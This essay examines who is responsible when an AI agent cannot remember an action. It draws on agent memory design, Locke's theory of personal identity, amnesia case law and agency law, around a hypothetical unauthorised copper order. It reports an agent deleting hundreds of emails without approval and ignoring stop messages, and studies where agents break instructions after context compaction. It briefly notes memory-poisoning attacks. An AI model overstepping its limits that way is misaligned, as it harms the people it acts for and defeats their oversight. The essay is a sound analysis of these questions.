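# Responsibility for actions an AI agent took but can no longer remember

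## How can an AI agent act and later have no memory of it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a neural network trained to produce text, chooses what to do next and other programs carry it out. Companies let agents edit files, place orders and move money, often for hours at a time with nobody watching each step. When one of those actions causes a loss, people want to know who must explain it and who must pay. They usually start by asking whoever did it, but an AI agent may be unable to answer. The agent may still be at work, and its cryptographic key may have signed the order, but nothing now running has any trace of the action. This problem is related to several older subjects, including company law, the philosophy of amnesia, the part of computer security that deals with proving who sent what, and agency law, where "agent" means someone who acts for another person, the principal.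 An AI agent is not automatically an agent in that legal sense.

An AI agent can act and later have no memory of it mainly because its parts last for different lengths of time. The model is the trained network, a set of numbers (the weights) that many customers can run at once. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so if an agent signs an order today, they will hold no record of it. An instance is one run of the model, and it ends when the run ends. At any moment, an instance can use only what fits in its context window, a limited amount of text that includes its instructions and the results of earlier steps. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the window as volatile working memory that vanishes at the end of each call to the model.

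A model with only a context window can only produce text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it also keeps track of a task over several turns and changes something outside itself. To make such changes, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs on request, and credentials, which are the passwords and keys that give those functions access to a bank account or an ordering system. Many agents also have stored memory, which consists of notes kept outside the model that the software feeds to later instances. Docker's *Memory Tool* describes a small database for these notes. In *Using agent memory*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the notes are text files in a directory that the agent reads and writes like any other files.

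### One order, from instruction to signature

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler runs a purchasing agent whose private instructions cap any order at $50,000. On 3 March the agent signs an order for $180,000 of copper wire. On 14 April the supplier demands payment. The signature is verified as the agent's, but the instance now running has nothing in its context about the order.

On 3 March the sequence might have gone like this. A stock system reports that copper wire is running low. A controlling program, which engineers call the harness, combines the wholesaler's instructions, any stored notes and the stock report into a text and sends it to the model. The model returns text that includes a tool call, a structured request that names a function ("place order") and its inputs (supplier, quantity, price). The model doesn't execute the call. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a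 design in which such a call can go through a proxy, which fetches the right credential from a vault and contacts the outside service, so the harness never handles the credential. Here the credential is a private key, and a signing service uses it to sign the order. The signed order goes to the supplier, a confirmation comes back into the context window as text, and the harness writes each event to a session log.

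By that evening the order is recorded in the supplier's files, the log, one instance's context and perhaps a note. The signing key holds no record of it, because signing doesn't change the key. An instance that starts the next morning can use the same key without knowing what was signed before.

The wholesaler's cap was weak because it was a line of text addressed to the model, and nothing in the signing service checked it. The supplier never saw it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which specifies an open standard for purchases by agents, instead has a user who will be absent sign an "open mandate" that states the conditions of purchase and limits such as a budget. The agent later closes the mandate on one specific transaction, and the firms that process the payment also receive the signed limits.

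### Five ways the memory can be missing

The simplest explanation for the agent's missing memory in April is that the session had ended. According to Anthropic, every session on its hosted service starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session closes. The weights and the key remain, and transcripts on that service persist until the customer deletes them. Strictly speaking, the April instance did not forget the order, because the order was never in its context.

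Stored memory exists to bridge that gap, and how well it does so depends on what the earlier instance wrote down. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents an instruction, which the company's software adds automatically, telling the model to assume that its context might vanish at any moment and to record its progress. "Progress" is a broad term, so a note of 3 March might read "copper wire reordered" and omit the price. Even with a full note, the April instance would learn of the order by reading about it, as an auditor would, rather than by remembering it.

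In compaction, when a long run risks overfilling the context window, the harness has a model write a summary, replaces the older text with it, and continues the run. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as a routine part of long runs, and agent systems often trigger it well before the window is full. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) points out that the summary is then the agent's only record of the history it replaced. If the wholesaler has kept a single session open since early March, the instance facing the supplier's demand once had the order in its context. Of the five explanations, this is the only one that resembles forgetting in the everyday sense. The weights, the key and any notes survive compaction, but the deleted passages survive only if they were stored elsewhere, such as in a session log.

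In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted each one partway, and had a model summarise the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one. Less severe compression would presumably lose less. Between early and late interruptions, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in web research but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in coding, partly because the agent could find the half-finished code in a repository. An order also leaves a record outside the agent's memory, so after compaction an agent might well find the copper order in the purchasing system but not the reason for it.

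A summary can also give an agent a memory of something that never happened. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries produced by OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent system. Up to 67.7% of the tasks listed as unfinished had no basis in the agent's tool results or the previous summary. The summarising model had inferred them, and the agent cannot tell such inferences from established facts. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific line of the summary.

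Compaction can also happen before an action and remove the instruction that should have prevented it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted hundreds. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the agent ignored her commands. But Yue wrote in her own post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, that the inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. Both accounts may be right, since the agent also kept going after several messages telling it to stop, which the lost instruction does not explain.

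Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar task 100 times. No session contained an unapproved deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. When the experimenters repeated the instruction after compaction, 13 sessions still went wrong, so the missing text explains much of the problem but not all of it. In wider tests, the summarising models kept an average of 17% of such side conditions. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports the same jump with company policies, from no violations while the policy was visible to 30% after a single compaction. The wholesaler's $50,000 cap is this kind of condition. One compaction could have removed it from the agent's context on the morning of 3 March, and another could have removed the order itself a week later.

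The memory may also be missing because another copy did the work, in which case no time need pass at all. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* explains how an agent can hand tasks to copies of itself. The copies share files and vault credentials, but each has its own isolated history. One copy could sign for the copper while the coordinating instance reconciles invoices, and the coordinator would learn only what the copy reported back. Here the weights, the key and the logs all survive, and so may the memory, in a place where nobody has thought to look. A copy of this kind keeps its earlier turns until someone archives its thread, so the wholesaler could in principle put its questions to the very instance that signed. (Whether two copies count as one agent is a separate puzzle.)

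Suppose instead that the agent did write a full note on 3 March, but the note no longer exists. It could have been deleted without bad faith, since the Memory tool documentation advises developers to delete files that have gone unread for a long time. Anthropic's hosted service keeps old versions of notes as an audit trail, but it guarantees the history of a deleted note for only 30 days. The copper case spans 42 days, so a note written on 3 March and deleted on 5 March could drop out of the version history in the first week of April, before the supplier's demand arrives. Deletion can also be incomplete. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries and search indexes made from a note often retain its content after the note itself is gone.

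Notes can change without disappearing. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises stored memory between them, with or without a person approving the edits. Attackers can also alter notes. Chu cites a test in which researchers planted false entries in agents' memories through ordinary queries alone and succeeded 98.2% of the time, and warns that a corrupted memory can influence an unrelated session weeks later. An altered note may be worse for the wholesaler than a missing one. If the note reads "copper order cancelled", the April instance will repeat that to the supplier. Neither kind of edit changes the weights, the key or the session log, so someone who compares the note with the log can find the change. The April instance had the true account only if it read the note before the edit.

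Finally, the wholesaler may have switched to a new model in late March. Anthropic designed its service so that each component can change without disturbing the others, and an agent's definition lists its model as one setting among several. The agent can therefore keep its name, instructions and key while a different model makes its decisions. Its notes can move too, since Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes them as files that developers can export. The switch would not explain the missing memory, because the old model's weights never contained the order and a new instance of that model would not remember it either. But after the switch, nobody can run the old model again on the same text to see what it does unless its developer still offers it.

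Over six weeks several of these things can happen to one agent. The supplier's signed copy looks the same whichever of them did.

### Four questions about one order

The question of who is "responsible" for the copper order combines four questions that need separate answers. They are easy to merge. AP2's documentation, for example, lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and various payment firms as parties who might be accountable for an incorrect purchase, as if naming one of them would be a complete answer.

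Attribution concerns whose act the order was. Answerability concerns who has a duty to explain it and respond to questions. Liability is the legal duty to pay, repair the damage or bear a penalty. Blameworthiness is the moral question of whether anyone deserved reproach.

Suppose the session log survives and shows that a long session on 3 March was compacted at noon, that the summary kept the task but omitted the spending limit, that the agent signed the order at one o'clock, and that the session closed that night. The log and the signature are enough to attribute the order to the wholesaler's agent, but whether the law treats it as the wholesaler's own act is a separate question. The wholesaler, probably through its purchasing manager, has the duty to explain the order, because the running instance can only read the log like anyone else. The wholesaler could be liable for the full $180,000,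 with a claim against the firm that built the harness if their contract allows one. Nobody in particular might be to blame, or the engineer might be slightly to blame for relying on a line of text to enforce the spending limit.

If the cap had still been in the context when the agent signed, the supplier's demand would be the same, but investigators would look more closely at the model and the people who tested it. If the manager had instead wiped the log on 10 April to avoid embarrassment, the agent would still have placed the order and the price would still be $180,000. But the wholesaler would have lost its means of explaining the order, and the manager would be to blame for wiping the log, a separate matter from the purchase. If a thief had instead used the key, the signature would still verify, but the agent would not have acted. The wholesaler may still have to pay because it guarded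 the key badly.

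## Does forgetting an act end a person's responsibility for it?

In April the wholesaler's AI agent can learn about the copper order only from records. A head injury, a stroke or a night of heavy drinking can leave a person in the same position, and people have argued for more than three centuries about whether such a person is still responsible for what they did. The best-known argument that they are not is in a chapter the English philosopher John Locke added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694.

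Locke begins by separating a man from a person. A man, in his usage, is a living human body, which remains the same man for as long as one continuous life runs through its changing matter. A person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. The two usually go together, but Locke thinks they can come apart, and that only the person matters for reward and punishment. He calls "person" a "forensic term", a word for settling whose an action is and what its owner deserves. His argument about forgetting then needs three premises:

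1. It is just to punish someone for an act only if they are the same person who did it.
2. Someone is the same person who did an earlier act only if their consciousness reaches back to that act.
3. When someone has forgotten an act totally and for good, their consciousness no longer reaches back to it.

If all three are true, it is unjust to punish people for acts they have totally forgotten. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The third premise covers only memories lost "beyond a possibility of retrieving them", and Locke points out that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. The argument is also only about punishment, so it doesn't settle whether someone who broke a window and forgot doing it has to pay for the damage.

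The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Locke defends with imaginary cases. If Socrates awake and Socrates asleep shared no consciousness, he argues, punishing the waking Socrates for what the sleeping one thought would be as unfair as punishing a man for what his identical twin did without his knowledge. In another case, two consciousnesses use one body, one by day and the other by night. Locke takes the day-man and the night-man to be as distinct as Socrates and Plato, which would mean that neither deserves punishment for the other's crimes. He also asks how being punished for deeds in a former life, of which one can have no consciousness, would differ from starting life in misery.

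Locke also appeals to the law, which does not punish "the sober man for what the mad man did". This supports him less than he supposed, because courts excuse an insane man for the state he was in when he acted, and would do so even if he later remembered every detail.

Courts punish drunkards for crimes they can't remember, which is an obvious difficulty for Locke. He answers that judges have little choice. Once the prosecution has proved the crime, the defendant can't prove that he lacks consciousness of it, and judges cannot tell "what is real, what counterfeit". Locke thinks it reasonable to expect that on Judgement Day, when all secrets are open, nobody will have to answer "for what he knows nothing of". On this account, courts punish people who have forgotten their crimes because the amnesia can't be verified, so a court that knew it was real would lose its reason to punish them.

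### Molyneux, Reid and the meaning of "consciousness"

The Irish philosopher William Molyneux, whose suggestion had led Locke to write the chapter, accepted what it says about sleepwalkers but not about drunkards. As Boeker recounts in *Locke on Relations, Identity, Persons, and Personal Identity*, Molyneux wrote to Locke that drunkenness "is it self a Crime" and so can't excuse another one. Locke had time to change the passage before it went to press but refused. If a court may punish a man for something of which he is "allow'd not to be conscious", he replied, "it overturns my hypothesis". He described a man who drinks so much that he develops a fever and commits a crime during an hour's frenzy. Anyone who would spare this man, Locke argued, should also spare the drunkard without a fever, since both crimes had the same cause and both men acted without consciousness.

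Molyneux's objection challenges only the first premise, because a person could also be responsible for an act through an earlier choice that they do remember. Locke's fever case doesn't really answer this objection. Most people who would spare the feverish man would probably do so because he couldn't have foreseen the fever, whereas everybody knows the effects of drinking.

Boeker finds two requirements in Locke's examples. The person must have been conscious when acting, and must later be able to remember the act as their own. The feverish man and the sleepwalker fail both, so readers who want to excuse them may be responding only to the first failure. A test of the second requirement alone needs someone who knew what they were doing and forgot it afterwards.

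In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave a counterexample to Locke's memory test for personal identity, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general is the boy. But the general doesn't remember the flogging, so by the same test he is not the boy.

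The usual repair is to require only a chain of overlapping memories, so that the general counts as the same person as the boy because the officer's memories link them. This preserves the theory of identity, but the argument about punishment then fails, because the general is the same person as the boy even though he has totally forgotten the orchard. Joseph Butler had objected more bluntly in 1736 that being conscious of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, and so can't be what makes one the same person. If Butler is right, a person who forgets loses some knowledge of who they are but remains the same person.

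Both critics assumed that by "consciousness" Locke meant memory. Galen Strawson (2015), in *'The Secrets of All Hearts'*, denies this. He reads Locke as saying that to be conscious of an act is to experience it as one's own, with the self-concern that involves. On this reading, "person" refers to the accountable self, and not simply to a kind of thing, as "human being" does. According to Boeker, Strawson treats the failure of transitivity as a feature of Locke's view, on which the general and the boy are one human being but the general no longer has to answer for robbing the orchard.

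Strawson also considers people who know they did something but can't remember doing it. In his example, someone who fell from a boat may remember the fall from the inside, with the water rushing up, or may remember only that they fell, which somebody else could remember equally well. People can feel responsible for an act they know about only in the second way. Locke's text seems to rule out such responsibility, because it requires the same consciousness of the act that the person had when they acted. Strawson suggests that the feeling may show that the person is still concerned in the act in the way Locke requires.

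This would make the third premise false for people with amnesia who take the act as theirs once they hear about it. But it has a serious drawback, because a callous man who shrugs at the news may escape responsibility while a decent man who is horrified by it stays accountable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Winkler, who defends a related reading, replies that people don't choose what their consciousness reveals as their own. That rules out deliberately disowning an act, but it doesn't address the man who is honestly unmoved. On Margaret Atherton's reading, a person lasts as long as a single centre of consciousness does, much as an animal lasts as long as its life. This avoids the problem, but it also means that ordinary forgetting would end nobody's responsibility.

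### Whether blame fades

The first premise has modern opponents too. David Shoemaker argued in *Responsibility Without Identity* (2012) that one need not be the same person as the wrongdoer to be responsible for the wrong. Sebo likewise holds in *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) that people can be responsible for an action they did not perform. He argues that we would be responsible for most of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds.

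In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (2018), Khoury and Matheson reject the view that being the same person is enough to keep someone blameworthy for an act to exactly the same degree. They grant that nobody can change the past, so it will always be true that the wrongdoer was blameworthy at the time. But that person may no longer be blameworthy now, just as a fast swimmer may no longer be fast at seventy.

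The objection starts from how little personal identity requires. One leading theory holds that a person is a living organism and survives as long as its vital functions continue. The other, which Derek Parfit developed, holds that a person survives through psychological continuity. Two stages of a life are directly connected when a memory, belief, desire or intention in the later stage comes, in the right way, from the earlier one. The connection is strong if the number of these links is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Continuity is a chain of strong connections, so Reid's general can be the same person as the boy whose flogging he has forgotten. On either theory, someone can remain the same person while gradually losing everything distinctive about their mind.

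Khoury and Matheson imagine Leon, a conquistador who massacres the people of an island at the age of thirty and then lives for another five centuries. He changes slowly, and by 530 he is saintly, with no memory of the massacre and none of the beliefs and desires that led to it. He is still the same person under both theories. Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer blameworthy, because to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to them, and he no longer has that flaw. They propose that blame lasts to the extent that the relevant psychological connections last. A person is as blameworthy as on the day of the act if all of these connections remain, and not blameworthy at all if none do. They leave open what happens in between, and which connections count most.

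On this view, memory is only one of several kinds of connection. Someone who wakes from a coma with no memory of the past three weeks, but with the same greed and contempt for shopkeepers, has lost very little of what matters and should be nearly as blameworthy as before. Leon escapes blame because he has become a different sort of man, and his forgetting is only part of that change. Khoury and Matheson also allow that, even though he is no longer to blame, he may owe compensation if he benefited from the massacre, and perhaps some explanation to people who reasonably take him to be guilty.

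Not everyone accepts the verdict on Leon. Clarke's *Still Guilty* argues that blameworthiness is permanent, even for a wrongdoer who has lost all the relevant psychological states. Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, replies that becoming blameworthy and remaining so need separate explanations. He adds that a person who stops being blameworthy has not been cleared, because they must have been blameworthy to begin with. Hadi Fazeli argues in a dissertation that blame shrinks as wrongdoers receive the harm they deserve. Forgetting does not in itself reduce blameworthiness for Clarke or Fazeli, but for Khoury and Matheson it usually has a small effect.

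According to McDougal (2024), in *Amnesia and Punishment*, philosophers have largely overlooked whether forgetting a crime changes the punishment a person deserves. Most who have addressed the question side with Locke, who held that people deserve punishment only for crimes they remember. McDougal rejects this view partly because it would let offenders manipulate how much punishment they deserve, and thinks the unease many people feel about punishing amnesiacs is better explained as a reason for mercy. Offenders who have lost access to their old motives can't fully understand how they brought the punishment on themselves, or fit the decision to commit the crime into the story of their lives. A judge could therefore be more lenient while still holding that they deserve the full sentence.

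Alexander Pruss (2025) argues that forgetting an act doesn't automatically change what a person deserves for it. Someone whose heroic act causes amnesia still deserves the reward, and if amnesia doesn't automatically cancel what is owed for a good act, it doesn't automatically cancel what is owed for a bad one. Giving a medal to the hero's twin would plainly be a mistake, while giving it to the hero who has forgotten would not, so we don't accept the hero's reward merely because a misplaced reward hurts nobody.

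At least one intuition supports the opposite view. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes Tenacious, who has lost almost every link with an earlier self but still seems to feel guilt and shame when reminded of a crime. The writer guesses that fewer people would oppose punishing Tenacious than would oppose punishing a similar offender without that memory. If so, one memory may be enough to keep a person liable to punishment when few other links to the earlier self remain, but this would not show that punishment always requires a memory of the crime.

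### A court that accepted the amnesia

If Locke was right about why courts punish people for acts they have forgotten, judges who know a defendant's amnesia is real should hesitate to hold him responsible. *Robert Wilson v. United States of America* (1968) comes close to testing this, because the government conceded that Wilson's amnesia was genuine and permanent.

On the evening of 2 October 1964, two men with handkerchiefs over their faces robbed Gerald Fells at gunpoint in Washington and drove off in his Mustang. About twenty minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy and took more than $400 and three bottles of a drug. Police chased the Mustang until it missed a curve and hit a tree. One of the two men inside was dead. The other, Robert Wilson, had a fractured skull and remained unconscious for three weeks. Money, a gun and some of Fells's belongings lay around the wreck. A pharmacy employee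 identified Wilson, and Fells testified that he "closely resembled" one of the robbers. Wilson could not remember anything between the afternoon of the robberies and waking up, and almost certainly never would. His mental condition was otherwise normal.

A judge found Wilson unfit for trial, and he spent 14 months in a hospital. A second judge found him fit, and a third, sitting without a jury, convicted him on five counts of robbery and assault with a pistol. The issue on appeal was whether it had been fair to try him when he couldn't tell his lawyer anything about the night of the crimes.

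Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the appeals court, rejected the government's position that amnesia without a mental illness can never make a defendant unfit. He also declined to make amnesia an automatic bar. The ordinary test of competence asks whether defendants can consult their lawyers with reasonable understanding and grasp the proceedings against them. A judge can only predict before a trial how much the missing memory will matter, so Wright required a second look at the end, before sentencing, with written findings on six factors:

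1. how far the amnesia affected the defendant's ability to consult and help his lawyer;
2. how far it affected his ability to testify for himself;
3. how far others could reconstruct the evidence without him, including any plausible alibi;
4. how far the government helped with that reconstruction;
5. how strong the prosecution's case was, and above all whether it ruled out every reasonable hypothesis of innocence;
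6. anything else that bore on whether the trial was fair.

Under the fifth factor, if there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established an alibi or another defence with his memory intact, the court had to presume that he would have done so. If the trial proved unfair, the government could try him again, but the court would dismiss the charges if the government could not cure the unfairness. Wright sent the case back for these findings.

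Judge Leventhal voted with Wright to avoid a three-way split, but would have upheld the conviction. He conceded that Wilson might have testified, for example, that his dead companion forced him to take part. But he thought a lost defence should count only if there was a reasonable possibility of one, and he saw none. He also saw no important difference between a man too drunk to remember and one who "ran into a tree ten minutes later". If the evidence is clear, either can be asked to "hold himself to account if he is a man of conscience". Locke had based the judgment of conscience on what people remember, whereas Leventhal thought it could rest on evidence from others.

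Judge Fahy dissented, writing that trying Wilson for events from which he was "mentally absent" was much like trying him in his absence. An ordinary suspect who can't say where he was on a certain day may still know that he has never sold drugs, but Wilson couldn't rule out anything. A further hearing wouldn't help, since he would be just as unable to assist his lawyer there. Yet Fahy too thought it obvious that the injuries would not relieve Wilson of responsibility if a fair trial were possible.

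Three judges accepted that the amnesia was real, and none thought it ended responsibility. They disagreed about how much a defendant needs his memory as evidence, since it may be the only source for things nobody else saw. Their agreement about responsibility is hard to reconcile with Locke's explanation of what courts do. His moral claim could still be right, because judges can be wrong about justice, but he can no longer say that courts would agree with him if they could tell whether a defendant had really forgotten.

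Other courts have been less generous than Wright's. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* (2007) reports that in *United States v. Andrews* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank robber who said that heroin and alcohol had left him with no memory of the early to middle part of 2001. The judges used a similar list of factors but refused to require a second review after the trial, noting that no other federal circuit had adopted one. The article also shows that feigned amnesia is a practical concern for courts, as Locke thought. In one study, 23% of male forensic inpatients facing serious charges had claimed some amnesia for the crime, though some of those claims may have been true.

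An earlier English decision, *R v Podola* (1959), was stricter. Guenther Podola, on trial for shooting a police officer dead in London, said he remembered nothing about it. A jury found his amnesia wasn't genuine. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that even genuine amnesia would not have made him unfit for trial, because his mind was otherwise normal and he could follow the proceedings.

### Understanding a punishment without remembering the crime

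Locke was writing about whether a punishment is just, which is a separate question from whether a trial is fair. The US case closest to his question concerns the death penalty. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and was sentenced to death. After a series of strokes, including major ones in 2015 and 2016, he developed vascular dementia and said he could no longer remember the killing. The Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, prohibits a state from executing a prisoner who cannot rationally understand the reason for the execution. The first issue in the Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) was whether losing the memory of the crime is enough to bar execution under that rule.

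"Moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment," Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court majority. The test concerns "understanding, not memory", and a person can understand an event without remembering it. People can understand the Civil War although nobody alive remembers it, and an adult can understand their mother's account of how the school once sent them home for hitting a classmate. Similarly, someone who blacked out a crime and later learned of it could see why the state wanted to punish them.

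Justice Kagan wrote that memory loss may still make a prisoner unfit for execution if it combines with other impairments so that the prisoner can no longer understand the punishment. This might happen to someone who has "difficulty preserving any memories" and so quickly forgets even what they have just learned about the crime and the sentence, or to someone who can't take the information in to begin with. The Supreme Court sent Madison's case back to Alabama because the state court might have wrongly assumed that only delusions, and not dementia, could make a prisoner unfit for execution.

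Half of Locke's legal evidence is that the law does not punish "the mad man for the sober man's actions". The insanity defence doesn't explain this half, but the ruling fits it. The law can spare the madman because he doesn't understand what is happening to him, without treating him as a second person.

*Madison* may not settle much about whether forgetting ends responsibility. By the time of the hearing, Madison's lawyers had conceded that amnesia alone does not bar an execution, so neither side was arguing for Locke's conclusion. Justice Alito, dissenting with two others, complained that the lawyers had switched questions after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. The decision also sets only a constitutional minimum. And understanding why the state wants to punish an act is different from understanding why one did it. Madison can learn from a verdict that he killed a man, but he can't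 recover his reasons from it, and McDougal thinks an amnesiac needs those reasons to make sense of the punishment.

### Unaware at the time, or forgetful afterwards

Wilson and Madison lost their memories after the crimes, but a defendant who was unaware while acting is in a much stronger position. Lawyers call it automatism when someone's body moves without the mind's control, as in a convulsion or some sleepwalking. The person has not acted voluntarily and may have a complete defence, although courts class some forms of automatism as insanity and are less forgiving of people who brought the state on themselves. In *Bratty v Attorney-General for Northern Ireland* (1961), a leading British case, Lord Denning warned that an act is not involuntary simply because the person doesn't remember it.

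Being unaware of an act is easily confused with forgetting it later, because a defendant in either situation will testify that he remembers nothing. A court therefore has to look at what he did at the time, such as whether he covered his face or fled from the police. Intoxication makes this harder because it can affect both awareness and memory. In a footnote to *Wilson*, Leventhal observed that intoxication may rule out the specific intent that robbery requires, while leaving a person responsible for crimes that require less. That depends on the person's state of mind during the act, not on what he remembers afterward.

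Locke's sleepwalker and his feverish drinker are cases of automatism. Their lack of conscious control when they acted is a good reason to excuse them, regardless of what they remember later.

How the memory was lost also matters. Bernecker, in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, contrasts an accused person who lost the memory through no fault of their own with one who deliberately took a forgetting pill before doing wrong. The first may be able to cite the loss in mitigation, or as evidence of unfitness for trial. If desert depended on memory, the second could secure an acquittal in advance by taking the pill. By Molyneux's reply to Locke, however, people can be held responsible for arranging not to remember. The same reasoning applies to a company that sets up its agents to forget.

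It is less clear when amnesia counts as voluntary. Fahy quoted a *Yale Law Journal* note, according to which amnesia is truly voluntary only if the person meant to destroy the memory, or at least knew that their conduct would probably do so. Wilson was reckless to flee from the police at high speed, but he did not do so in order to forget.

### What carries over to an instance that reads a log

Given the session log, the April instance can report what the agent bought and at what price, and work out why the supplier wants money, all without recalling the order. Kagan's adult does the same with the story about the classmate. Two of the *Wilson* factors also apply with little change, namely how much outsiders can reconstruct and whether the party that holds the records helps them. The records may be much better than any available about a getaway driver, because a log can contain the exact text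 the model acted on.

The difference between automatism and amnesia helps here too, because it directs attention to the agent's state when it signed the order on 3 March. Whether the spending cap was still in its context then matters more than whether the running instance remembers the order in April. The parallel with automatism is loose, since an agent that has lost its spending limit still places a coherent order.

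Kagan's exception describes some agents better than her rule does. An agent without stored memory can discuss the log sensibly on Monday but need to see it again on Tuesday. An explanation or reprimand would have no effect on such an agent beyond the session.

Locke saw that false memories also pose a problem for his theory. If being conscious of an act makes it one's own, someone who falsely remembers committing another person's crime would deserve the punishment for it. He could only trust in God's goodness to prevent such a "fatal error". An AI agent has no such safeguard against the invented tasks that Min and Chen found in summaries, so an instance's apparent memory of placing an order is weak evidence that the agent placed it.

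All these courts could take for granted that the person before them was the person who had acted, but that assumption doesn't carry over to AI agents. Nobody doubted that the man in the dock was the man from the wrecked Mustang, or that the prisoner with dementia was the person the jury had convicted. Being told was therefore enough, since Madison was hearing about himself when he heard about the killing. The April instance, however, learns from the log only that an agent with a certain name and key bought copper. In Strawson's terms this is knowledge from the outside, and it cannot by itself make the order the instance's own act.

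Similar behavior also isn't enough to make the April instance responsible for what the March instance did. Khoury and Matheson describe twins, Barry and Larry, one of whom, Barry, robs a liquor store and kills its owner. Larry is not to blame for this, however similar the twins are. The connections that preserve blame have to run from the earlier mind to the later one, and two instances of a model may resemble each other only because they came from the same weights, as do the instances that other customers run. Notes passed from one instance to the next would supply some of these connections, but it is hard to say whether enough of them would make one lasting agent. Sebo's argument looks more promising for something so short-lived because it doesn't require the responsible party to have performed the act. But it concerns people and their own past actions, and an instance would first have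 to be the kind of thing that can be responsible at all.

The wholesaler has none of these difficulties. It is the same company in April as it was in March, and it can read the log. The law on amnesia gives no reason to think that a party in that position is released from a debt because it doesn't remember incurring it.

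## When is an agent's forgotten act legally the act of the person it works for?

Forgetting a debt doesn't cancel it, but the wholesaler may have a better defence in arguing that the debt was never its own. Its purchasing agent bought $180,000 of copper wire against instructions, and nobody at the company decided to buy it. Human clerks have long made unauthorised purchases too, and agency law determines when a clerk's act counts as the employer's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises case law, and American judges often follow it although no legislature enacted it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

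Software may be unable to enter a relationship of that kind. But how these rules treat forgetting is easiest to see with a human, so suppose for now that a clerk signed the order on 3 March and by 14 April remembers nothing about it.

### Authority at the moment of signing

An employee has actual authority for an act if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what his employer has said or done that the employer wants him to do it. No employer spells out everything, so this authority extends to details left open. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, though UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Since the manager stressed the urgency and didn't mention cost, the assistant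 probably had authority to pay the higher price. Forgetting the parcel a month later wouldn't change this, because his authority depends on what he could reasonably believe when he sent it.

A clerk who remembered the $50,000 cap had no actual authority to spend $180,000. The answer is less clear if he forgot the cap before signing, which is roughly what happens when compaction removes an instruction from an AI agent's context. He may sincerely believe that his employer wants the wire, but his belief must also be reasonable given what the employer told him, and he would struggle to show that after forgetting a clear limit. With software, one could judge reasonableness by the text still in the context window or by everything the wholesaler had put there since the agent was set up. The second approach seems closer to the Restatement, which refers to what the principal communicated rather than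 what the agent retained.

The supplier can usually ignore this puzzle, because it can rely on apparent authority. A clerk has apparent authority if the supplier reasonably believes that he may act for the wholesaler and if "that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations". This depends on how the wholesaler presented the clerk, so a private cap doesn't affect it, and neither does anything the clerk forgets later. If in January the wholesaler gave the supplier an AI agent's public key, described the agent as its purchasing system, and then paid for every order signed with that key, the supplier would have good reason to think that the next signed order was genuine and authorised. But if no earlier order had exceeded $45,000, an order four times that size might be odd enough that a careful supplier would telephone first.

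The signature alone can't create apparent authority. If the wholesaler had never told the supplier about the key, directly or through its conduct, the supplier would have only the agent's own claim to be authorised, and an agent can't give itself authority by claiming to have it.

Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects the supplier because nobody would deal with agents if employers could hold people to the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, describes a case that shows how severe this protection can be. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co.* (1912), a firm's agent tricked a client into conveying her investments to him. The firm knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it, but the House of Lords still held it liable because the transaction looked to the client like the kind the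 agent had authority to conduct. If a principal can be liable for an act it never knew about, it can hardly escape liability because its agent has forgotten the act.

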